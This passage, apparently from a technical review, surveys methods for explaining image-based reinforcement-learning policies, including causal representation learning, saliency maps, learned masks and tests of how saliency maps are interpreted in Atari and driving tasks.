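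The definition is easier to apply to a policy network in one way, because the images are the network's only input, so nothing hidden can influence its action by another route. Anyone with a copy of the network can also run as many experiments as they like. But if the policy always takes the same action on the same input, the visual cause of "down" is simply the class of inputs on which the policy outputs "down". This is true and complete, but it doesn't explain the action. An explanation would still have to describe the class in terms such as the heights of the ball and the paddles, and the definition doesn't provide a way to divide the class up.

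### Causal signals in collections of photographs

Wang and colleagues suggest two remedies for policies that act on images. One comes from *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016), which tried to tell causes from effects in photographs without intervening. It says that cars cause the presence of wheels, for instance, if removing the cars from scenes would make wheels disappear more often than removing the wheels would make cars disappear.

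The method of Lopez-Paz and colleagues relies on traces that a causal direction can leave in data. Let $X$ and the noise $E$ each be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $Y := X + E$. For any value of $X$, the possible values of $Y$ cover a range of width 1. The range of possible values of $X$, however, depends on $Y$. If $Y$ is 1, $X$ could be anything from 0 to 1, but if $Y$ is 0.1, $X$ must lie between 0 and 0.1. The noise is independent of the supposed cause in only one direction, which suggests that $X$ is the cause. They trained a network to recognise such traces in artificial scatterplots. On a standard collection of 100 real pairs of variables, it identified the right direction 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the previous best method.

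They then applied it to 20 types of object in about 99,000 photographs, using 512 feature scores that another network had computed for each photograph. For each type of object, they picked the 1% of features that looked most like effects of the object and the 1% that looked most like causes. Effects of an object are often its own parts, so the apparent effects should lie mainly inside the box that marks the object. To check this, they blacked out the box and measured how much each feature's score changed, though they noted that blacking out pixels is not an intervention on the scene. The scores of the apparent effects changed more than those of the apparent causes for all 20 types, and for 16 types when they used the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%.

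Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at about one in a million. This estimate treats the types as independent, but they share photographs and features, so the true probability is probably higher. Some direct links between objects that the method produced in preliminary experiments, such as "television causes chair", are also hard to believe.

The method does not solve Wang and colleagues' problem because it needs features that another network has already extracted, and its test also needed labelled objects. It deals with whether objects are present, but in Pong the ball and paddles are nearly always present and their positions vary. If someone had already measured two heights, the method could in principle suggest which one influences the other. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) considers the approach cruder than intervening, but possibly the only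 option when little is known in advance.

### Learning the variables with an autoencoder

The other remedy, *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), tries to learn the variables themselves. It builds on the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards independent standard normal distributions. Researchers hope that each number will come to represent a single factor, such as the height of the ball, which they call disentanglement.

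Images alone can't guarantee this. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless one makes further assumptions about the data or the model. Suppose two independent, normally distributed numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ set the heights of a ball and a paddle. Now define

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These numbers are also independent and normally distributed. A decoder that converts them back into $z_1$ and $z_2$ before drawing produces exactly the same images, so we cannot tell from any number of images which pair is right. The choice matters for an explanation because raising $z_1$ by 1 moves only the ball, while raising $w_1$ by 1 moves the ball and the paddle by 0.71 each.

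Independence is also the wrong goal when the factors influence each other. Yang and colleagues give the example of a pendulum under a lamp, where the pendulum's angle and the lamp's position determine where the shadow falls and how long it is. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. CausalVAE therefore inserts a causal layer between encoder and decoder. The encoder produces independent noise terms $\epsilon$, and the layer turns them into related variables $z$:

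$$z = A^{\mathsf T} z + \epsilon$$

The matrix $A$ contains the strength of each arrow. With a single arrow of strength 1 from ball to paddle, the model is the toy Pong model from the first section, except that the noise is rescaled to standard normal. A further layer lets us set one variable and pass the change on to its effects but not to its causes. The decoder then draws the result, which can be a picture that doesn't occur in the training data, such as a lamp and a pendulum without a shadow.

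To get around the impossibility result, Yang and colleagues supply a label for each concept with every training image. The labels fix what each variable stands for and also help the model learn the arrows between variables. To use CausalVAE for Pong, someone would have to decide that the ball's height matters and measure it in the training images, which is the hardest part of the work. The model would then add the arrows and a way to draw altered images, which is still useful. The need for labels extends beyond this design. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023), which replaces the structural causal model with a different kind of layer, also cites the view that unsupervised methods are insufficient.

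### Testing a summary by intervening

More recent work starts from interventions instead of labels. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues treat an episode as one large causal model, with a variable for the state, action and reward at each step. They look for a much smaller model with only two variables, the total reward $Y$ and a single cause $Z$ that summarises the states and actions.

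Their criterion for a good summary is interventional consistency. Write $\tau$ for the function that summarises the detailed variables and $\omega$ for the function that translates an intervention $i$ on the detailed model into one on the small model. The summary is exact if, for every intervention,

$$\tau_{\#}\left[P_{\mathcal L}^{(i)}\right] = P_{\mathcal H}^{(\omega(i))}$$

Intervening in the detailed model $\mathcal L$ and then summarising the outcome (left) must give the same probability distribution as intervening directly in the small model $\mathcal H$ (right).

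A summary can lose information needed to predict the effects of actions. Suppose an episode has two actions that don't affect each other, with total reward $Y := 2A_1 + A_2$ plus noise, and we summarize the actions as $Z = A_1 + A_2$. Raising either action by 3 raises $Z$ by 3, but $Y$ rises by 6 if the action is $A_1$ and by 3 if it is $A_2$. A model that uses only $Z$ can't predict both effects. With $Z = 2A_1 + A_2$ it can, because $Y$ then rises by the same amount as $Z$.

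The same test applies to the variables of an image. "Height of the ball" is a good summary for a policy only if different ways of placing the ball at a given height lead to the same action when the other variables stay the same. If the action also depended on the ball's colour, the test would fail because colour was missing from the variables.

Kekić and colleagues add a small random shift to each action the policy chooses, record the rewards that follow, and train the two functions to be as consistent as possible. They prove that if an exact summary exists, it is unique up to rescaling and adding a constant, provided that the noise is additive and a few other conditions hold. An autoencoder trained only on images has no such guarantee, because it never learns how the system responds when someone changes part of it. The proof assumes that an exact summary exists, which they show only for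 one class of models. They don't expect that class to cover every case, and they leave broader guarantees to future work. On ten artificial models from that class, training found the correct summary.

They also tried the method on two control tasks. In the first, which was to swing a pendulum upright, the summary showed that one trained policy did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The slides *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) give average rewards of −28.0 for starts on the right, where the policy swings clockwise, and −30.4 for starts on the left. In the second task, a simulated robot arm returned table tennis balls. Rewards tended to be low when the arm swung forward too early and when balls bounced near the net or flew towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400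 missed balls fit these findings.

These results explain the total reward of an episode, not why the agent took a particular action, such as moving left. The interventions also change the agent's actions rather than its observations. The method would need adapting for Atari games, because one can't add a small shift to a choice between "up" and "down". Kekić and colleagues propose shifting the continuous parameters from which the policy draws its choice.

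Kekić and colleagues did not test the method on images. The simulator supplied all the variables. For the pendulum, these were its angle, its speed and the torque. For the robot, they included joint angles, air pressures and the position of the ball. They write that policies with image inputs may need additional steps, such as segmentation or saliency maps, to represent the data appropriately.

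## Saliency maps from gradients, perturbations and learned masks

Saliency maps need less preparation than segmentation because nobody has to define the objects in advance. Most methods change the image and record how the policy's output responds. Some change a single pixel by a tiny amount, while others replace everything outside a chosen region. They also differ in which response they measure, so the meaning of a bright spot depends on the method.

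### Gradients

A gradient map scores each pixel by a derivative. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $a$ is the action the agent chose, the score is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

To compute the gradient, one runs the network on the image and then applies the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the Q-value. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights. For the Pong agent, a single backward pass gives all 28,224 derivatives. If one of them is 0.3, brightening the corresponding pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.003. For a policy that outputs probabilities, one instead differentiates the action's logit $z_a$, the score that the last layer turns into a probability with the softmax rule $p_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$.

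A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so it can miss the effect of a large one. Suppose the network's response to a ball pixel rises with brightness up to 0.5 and stays flat above that. At a brightness of 0.9, the derivative is zero, although deleting the ball would remove the whole response.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason why gradient maps are hard to read. The change to the input image that raises the output fastest usually has no physical meaning and moves the image away from those the game could draw. This is the same problem as the stray dot beside the ball, but over the whole screen.

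SmoothGrad makes the maps less noisy by averaging gradients computed on several copies of the image, each with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies and differentiates the activations of an internal feature layer instead of an action's score. Such a map shows what the network's features respond to, whether or not those features affect the chosen action.

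### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is largest at a chosen point and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The frame is blurred near the point and unchanged elsewhere. If the point lies on the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smudge, and the policy has less information about its position. The score of the point is half the squared change in the logits:

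$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2$$

They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network on their 80 by 80 frames, and then enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen. Their agents also estimate the value of the situation, meaning the future reward they can expect. Applying the same formula to this estimate gives a second map.

The two maps can light up at different times. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, strong agents dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. In one game, the value map was nearly inactive at first, lit up over the left end of the wall within 20 frames, and stayed lit for the next 70 frames.

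Blurring does not change a patch of uniform colour, so the interior of a large plain object gets a saliency score of zero even if the policy relies on it.

These agents receive one frame per step and carry a memory forward, but Greydanus and colleagues blur only the latest frame. In Pong, when the ball was approaching in a typical way, their map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Their explanation is that the game is so predictable that the agent needs little visual input. But the memory still contains the ball's path from earlier, unblurred frames, so the ball would have low saliency even if every action depended on it.

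To check their saliency maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a deliberate flaw. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of each frame and trained agents to predict that action. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried.

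They then showed videos of both Breakout agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Eleven students chose the control agent without saliency maps, and 18 chose it with them. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain may come from watching the agents a second time. The hint pixels were also an easy case, because they sat in a fixed place and had no other role in the game.

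### Which change in the output counts

The squared change scores all changes in the logits the same way. In 2020, Puri and colleagues proposed a more selective score called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out that SARFA has no perturbation method of its own, so it can be used with blurring or with covering part of the image.

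SARFA uses two quantities. The first is the drop in the chosen action's probability, $\Delta p = p_a(s) - p_a(s')$, where $s'$ is the altered image. For the second, one leaves out the chosen action, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and measures how far they moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

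$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

It is high only if the chosen action loses probability and the other actions keep their relative probabilities. Take a policy with three actions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, so that it prefers the first action, and blur three patches in turn:

| Blurred patch | Scores | Probability of first action | Half the squared change | SARFA |
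|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | – | – |
| A | (1, 0, −1) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.36 |

The squared change is three times as large for A as for B, but SARFA ranks B higher. Blurring A lowers every score by 1, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the policy does not change. Blurring B removes more than a third of the first action's probability. A bright spot on a map of squared changes may therefore mark something that has no influence on the action.

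If the three numbers are Q-values, the drop at A means that the agent can expect less reward whatever it does, as with the crop pests in the irrigation example. The squared change combines a patch's effect on expected reward with its effect on the choice of action, whereas SARFA measures only the second.

Patch C lowers the first action's probability exactly as much as B but also reverses the order of the other two actions. SARFA scores it slightly lower because its effect is less specific to the chosen action.

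When SARFA is applied to Q-values, its scores also depend on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the Q-values would be (20, 10, 0) before blurring B and (10, 10, 0) after, and B's SARFA score would rise from 0.39 to 0.67. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would behave the same in both versions of the game.

### Attention inside the policy

Some policies contain an attention layer, which produces a map without any change to the image. The layer divides the image into locations, gives each a weight $\alpha_i$, and passes on the weighted sum

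$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $v_i$ is the information the network has extracted at location $i$. Drawing the weights over the frame gives the attention map.

A location's effect on the action depends on both its attention weight and the value that the weight multiplies, so the weight alone does not measure the effect. Suppose an action's score is $h$, the weighted sum of the values at two locations. The first has weight 0.9 and value 1, and the second has weight 0.1 and value 20, so the score is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. Setting the first value to zero lowers the score by 0.9, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 2, even though the second location has a much smaller weight.

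The weights also depend on the image. If covering the first location shifts its weight to the second, the score rises from 2.9 to 20. This increase includes the effect of the change in weights, while the earlier figure of 0.9 was calculated with the weights fixed and so measures only the direct effect. The attention map shows neither effect. Later layers can further complicate its interpretation by discarding parts of $h$.

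The attention layer also has to be trained together with the agent, so this approach can't explain an existing policy that lacks one, as Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) note in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. Researchers also use "attention" for maps that a separate network produces after the agent is trained, and these maps don't have this restriction.

### Masks that leave the action unchanged

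Instead of testing patches one at a time, one can train a second network to find a region that is enough for the policy to act as usual. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version SSINet. It takes an image $s$ and outputs a mask $m(s)$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens whatever the mask leaves out. The training loss is

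$$L = \sum_s \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(m(s) \odot s) - \pi(s) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m(s) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises any difference between the policy's output on the masked image and on the original. The second adds up the mask's values, which penalises every pixel the mask keeps. To train SSINet, Shi and colleagues first let the finished policy play and record 50,000 images with its actions. They then train the half of SSINet that draws the mask. The other half, a copy of the policy's image-processing layers, stays fixed, as does the policy.

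A mask of this kind shows pixels that are sufficient for the action, which can differ from the pixels the action depends on. For example, a Pong policy might move down if the ball or the opponent's paddle is in the lower half of the screen. When both are there, either alone is enough, so the smallest mask keeps the ball, which has fewer pixels, and hides the paddle. Blurring one object at a time wrongly gives both a score of zero, because the policy still moves down.

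The penalty per pixel favours small objects even without such redundancy. Suppose each kept pixel adds a penalty of 0.01, the ball has 4 pixels and the paddle 32, and the mask must keep or hide each object whole. Keeping the ball adds a penalty of 0.04, while hiding it adds 0.05 to the first term. Keeping the paddle adds a penalty of 0.32, while hiding it adds 0.30 to the first term. The best mask therefore keeps the ball and hides the paddle, although the policy depends far more on the paddle.

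Black objects are also a problem, because multiplying black by any mask value leaves it black. The mask can therefore exclude a black object without penalty, since the policy's input doesn't change. Shi and colleagues found this problem in the game Tennis and avoided it by adding a small amount of brightness to every pixel.

The SSINet paper tests its method on Atari games and on Duckietown, a driving simulator in which a small car must follow the right-hand lane. The policy chose almost the same actions from masked images as from full ones, and on nine of ten Duckietown maps it earned more reward with the mask. The paper presents this as a sign that the mask keeps relevant information and filters out the rest. The higher reward also means that the hidden background had been hurting the original policy, and someone looking at the mask would not learn this.

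They call the highlighted features "task-relevant", not causal. To judge the masks, they marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the "true" features. Neither the share of these features that a mask kept nor the share of background that it removed predicted the driving reward well on its own. The product of the two shares explained between 50% and 76% of the variance in reward on four maps. This links good masks to good driving, but the "true" features are the ones a person would use, and the policy may use others.

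### Causes as helpful predictors

The word "causal" enters with a follow-up by the same group. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow it from Granger causality, a notion from the study of time series in which a cause is something that helps predict its effect. In their adapted definition, a set of features causes a sequence of actions if the policy chooses better actions with those features than without them. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the distance between the policy's action and the best possible action at step $t$, plus a small term for errors in the estimated value. The features count as a cause if

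$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\varepsilon_t^{\text{without}} - \varepsilon_t^{\text{with}}\right) > 0$$

Nobody knows the best action $a^*$, but the triangle inequality removes it from the calculation. If $a$ is the action on the full image and $\tilde a$ the action on the masked one, then

$$d(a^*, \tilde a) - d(a^*, a) \le d(\tilde a, a)$$

Making the right side zero guarantees that the hidden features didn't improve the action, and hence aren't causes under the definition. Their model, TSCI, therefore trains a mask $g$ to minimise

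$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left( d(\pi(\tilde s_t), \pi(s_t)) + \alpha\,|v(\tilde s_t) - v(s_t)| \right) - \beta \sum_t \lVert 1 - g(s_t) \rVert_1$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is the masked input and $v$ the policy's value estimate. The last term rewards hiding as much as possible. Apart from the value estimates and the discounting, this is SSINet's criterion again.

The definition differs from the interventional meaning of "cause" when a feature makes the agent perform worse. One of the weaker agents that Greydanus and colleagues examined played the racing game Enduro, and its saliency map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. If the mountains made the agent steer badly, they would be a cause in the interventional sense but not under the definition, because the agent would do better without them. The trained mask handles this case better than the definition, since hiding the mountains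 would change the action and so raise the loss.

TSCI trains on whole episodes of 64 steps, and Shi and colleagues emphasise that this lets it explain long-term behaviour. However, its loss is a weighted sum of errors at single steps, measured in states that the unmasked policy visited. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step counts about half as much as the first. They do report that the policy stays closer to its original behaviour over a whole game with TSCI's masks than with masks from two objectives that treat steps separately.

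*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* also tests more directly how the agent uses frames from different times, by hiding part of the content of chosen frames in the stack of four while the agent plays. Hiding the first, second or third frame alone did little harm, and hiding the newest alone did more. Hiding the last three nearly destroyed the agent's play, while hiding the first three did less damage. These results are consistent with an agent that relies most on the current frame and uses one or more earlier frames to detect motion, though some of the damage may occur because the agent never saw such incomplete stacks in training.

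### Matching the reward instead of the action

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind CausalVAE, argue that matching actions asks for too much. A car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 both avoid the oncoming vehicle and earn the same reward. A mask that must reproduce the exact angle may highlight details that make no difference to the outcome. They train the mask to preserve the reward $R$ instead:

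$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(m(s) \odot s))\right)^2\right] - \alpha\,\lVert m(s) \rVert_1$$

One can't differentiate this objective in the usual way because the reward comes from the game, which provides no derivatives. Yang and colleagues solve this with a second round of reinforcement learning. The mask network becomes part of a new agent, whose reward is highest when the masked and unmasked policies receive the same game reward. An extended version compares rewards over several steps.

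In Duckietown, the masks from action matching highlighted all three lane lines: white on the left, yellow in the middle and white on the right. The reward-based masks mostly highlighted only the right line. To see which was correct, Yang and colleagues removed lines from the simulated road and let the original policy drive. It drove about as well as before without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right one. The SSINet evaluation had marked the yellow centre line by hand as a "true" feature.

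They conclude that attention to the yellow line is redundant. In another test, they trained a policy on roads without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They argue that this policy's decisions can't depend on it. That doesn't quite follow, because a network can respond to a line it never saw in training, especially one that resembles the lines it did see.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the yellow line does affect the actions. When they removed it, the actions on masked and full images differed more, and when they added two more yellow lines, the actions differed less. They call this a kind of overfitting to the exact action. But the yellow line matters to someone who asks why the car steered by 0.12 instead of 0.15. They partly concede this, writing that features from action matching help users predict actions, while their own features mark what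 the agent needs to perform well.

Yang and colleagues use "causal" to mean having an effect on the reward, and they leave explicit causal models to future work. The map therefore reflects both the policy and the task. In one of their examples, an agent moves right, either to catch one ball or to avoid another. Changing the scoring rule could change the reward-based map even if the policy and its actions stayed the same.

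Rare rewards also make matching harder. By their count, only 1.36% of steps in Pong give a nonzero reward. At most other steps, the immediate reward is zero whatever the agent does, so even an entirely black mask would match it. The version that looks several steps ahead should be less affected.

The papers on SSINet, TSCI and reward consistency all compare methods by training new policies that see only the highlighted pixels. The average scores were:

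| Source of the mask | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 820 | 836 | 298 |
| Blurring | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 | – |
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 | – |
| Reward consistency | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |

Each figure averages five training runs. The three papers share several authors and report the same numbers for the gradient and blurring methods, so they don't independently confirm each other. The learned masks clearly keep more of what a player needs. However, the test doesn't involve the policy the mask is meant to explain, so a mask could score well by showing everything useful on the screen, including things that policy ignores.

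### A separate mask for each action

VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It draws one mask per action, so that the mask for "left" can be compared with the one for "jump". Hidden pixels receive the colour of the game's background instead of turning black. Let $z_{ij}$ be the policy's score for action $j$ when it sees the image through the mask for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full image. Apart from a constant factor, the two main losses are

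$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first is small if the policy scores $a$ higher than the other actions when given only the region for $a$. The second is small if $a$ scores higher with its own mask than with the other masks.

A third loss is lowest when the policy, given only the pixels outside each mask, assigns every action the same probability. This loss addresses the redundancy that SSINet can't detect. In the Pong example with two sufficient cues, a paddle left outside the mask would still make the policy move down, so the mask has to include both objects.

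A fourth loss keeps the masks small by comparing the average mask value with a target, by default 0.1. Zuo and colleagues write that they don't want to impose a minimum size, because an action with nothing in its favour should be allowed an empty mask. But the printed formula takes the absolute difference, so it penalises an empty mask as much as one that covers a fifth of the image.

VisionMask was tested in six environments, including the platform game Super Mario Bros, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a highway simulator. One measure was how often the policy chooses the same action when given only the masked image. The percentages below include results for RISE and Explainer, two methods from image classification. RISE averages over many random masks, while Explainer, like VisionMask, trains a mask network.

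| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |

This measure favours methods trained to do well on it over blur maps, which are designed to rank patches rather than filter the image. It also gives high scores to maps that show everything, which explains the high scores of RISE, whose maps cover almost the whole screen.

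Two other tests delete or insert pixels in order of importance and track the probability of the chosen action, so they use only the pixels' ranking. In the deletion test, VisionMask was within two percentage points of its best competitor in every environment, and it did worse than RISE on Mario. In the insertion test, its lead ranged from 0.2 points on the highway to 18.6 on Mario. The colour used to fill hidden pixels matters about as much as the method. When Zuo and colleagues used black instead of the background colour, VisionMask's insertion score on Mario fell from 67.5 to 51.7.

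Sixty-three people also viewed nine situations with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. Unlike the participants in Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II study, they didn't have to predict the agent's actions, so the result measures only how helpful the maps seemed to them.

Zuo and colleagues use "counterfactual" to mean removing a highlighted region and running the policy again. Mario was moving left, away from a piranha plant, but jumped to the right when the plant was removed. In Enduro, the agent accelerated once the car in front was gone, and in the submarine game Seaquest, it stopped firing once the shark behind it was gone. These interventions on the image give more information about the action than the map alone. However, they are three chosen examples, and there is no causal model, so nothing else in the scene responds to the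 removal. A person also had to recognise the highlighted pixels as a plant, a car and a shark, because the mask contains only a number for each pixel.

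## What happens when readings of saliency maps are tested

People who see a bright patch on a saliency map usually try to explain it, for example by saying that the agent is aiming at a gap in the wall or avoiding an enemy. Atrey and colleagues looked at how often researchers test such explanations, then tested three themselves.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

A survey covered 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, blurring, object or attention maps. Eleven of them used maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour, 46 in total. These papers always interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also included an inferred explanation, such as a strategy the agent had learned, and three came with further experiments. Nobody had tested any of the 21 claims based on gradient maps.

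Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded from generated images of Seaquest that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They then let it play, and most of its deaths were from suffocation.

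Some of the other claims can't be tested. One paper wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. In Breakout, Nikulin and colleagues saw two agents' attention settle on the gap they had made in the wall. They took this as a sign that one agent considered shooting through a tunnel a good strategy, but speculated that the other aimed wherever it had hit before. The maps alone can't show which explanation fits which agent.

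To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R\text{, which results in } B$$

$X$ is a set of things a person can name in the image, $R$ is a representation inside the network, and $B$ is behaviour over many frames. In the tunnel example, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel.

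### Changing the game instead of the picture

The next step is to change $X$ and see whether the saliency changes with it. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the game state, such as the position of each brick. The game then draws the image from that state, which avoids the smudges and missing corners left by editing pixels directly.

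If saliency reflects a learned concept of a tunnel, it should move with the tunnel, because the trained network stays the same. An object's saliency was measured as the average over a box around it, using gradient, blurring and object maps. The agents had the standard Atari network and learned by A2C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together.

In the original Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright at the tunnel, a gap in the bricks. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the gap became dimmer if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the saliency still didn't move with them. It also wasn't symmetrical when they mirrored the whole scene. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it was not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

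This test measured only the saliency map. The agent may still have aimed at the shifted tunnel, or only at tunnels in places where they had appeared in training. Recording where the ball went would help distinguish the two.

**The Amidar score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent had linked each score to the next move, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to come up at the same point on the route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency:

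| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The agent played worse to differing degrees, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour cannot be determined from saliency. They also write that the object-map correlations, from 0.041 to 0.274, are insignificant for all but one intervention, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Treating 1,000 consecutive steps as independent observations produces those p-values, but it overstates the evidence. Even the largest correlation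 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so their conclusion still holds despite the error.

However, altering the score display did change how the agent played. The map therefore correctly indicated that the policy depends on the display, but it couldn't show how the agent used it.

In Amidar, enemies close to the agent appeared brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. The researchers measured the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or further away. If the reading were right, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated both in the original frames and after the enemies were moved.

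| Map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

The range for object maps in ordinary play excludes a printed value of −0.298. Its p-value is 0.35, so it must be a misprint for about −0.03.

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any of the three maps and present the case as a warning that people see patterns that aren't there. For the blurring maps, however, their appendix shows that all five enemies were brighter when they were nearer in ordinary play. When the researchers set the distance themselves, the relation remained for only one enemy (−0.126, p = 0.01). An observer would therefore have seen a real correlation but probably misjudged its cause. There is less evidence on the other four enemies because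 they were less often salient, so the researchers moved them less often.

The experiments cover two games and one training method, and the networks have no memory. Atrey and colleagues expect the approach to work for other tasks with image inputs, and partly for networks with memory, where repeated interventions would interfere with each other. They chose the three readings because the behaviour looked unusual or interesting, or because the explanation was popular. We therefore can't estimate from the results what share of the other claims would fail.

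### Is a saliency map causal or associational?

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence a saliency map provides. Wang and colleagues call saliency methods associational and write that these methods calculate the correlation between a feature and an action. Atrey and colleagues describe the same methods as pixel interventions of a kind they class as distortions.

A version of the toy Pong model shows that the two descriptions can't both be right. Suppose an agent steers its paddle to the height of the ball and ignores the opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is correlated with the agent's target. If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 20 and the opponent's distance from it has one of 3, the correlation is 0.99. A method based on correlation would rank the opponent's paddle as highly important. Blurring that paddle doesn't change the agent's action,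 so it correctly gets a score of zero.

Blurring and object removal are causal methods because they measure a direct effect, with the other inputs held fixed. Gradients do the same for a very small change. Wang and colleagues write that these methods "can only capture direct effects", and a direct effect is a causal quantity. Their label suits attention maps better, since drawing the weights over a frame doesn't change any of the inputs.

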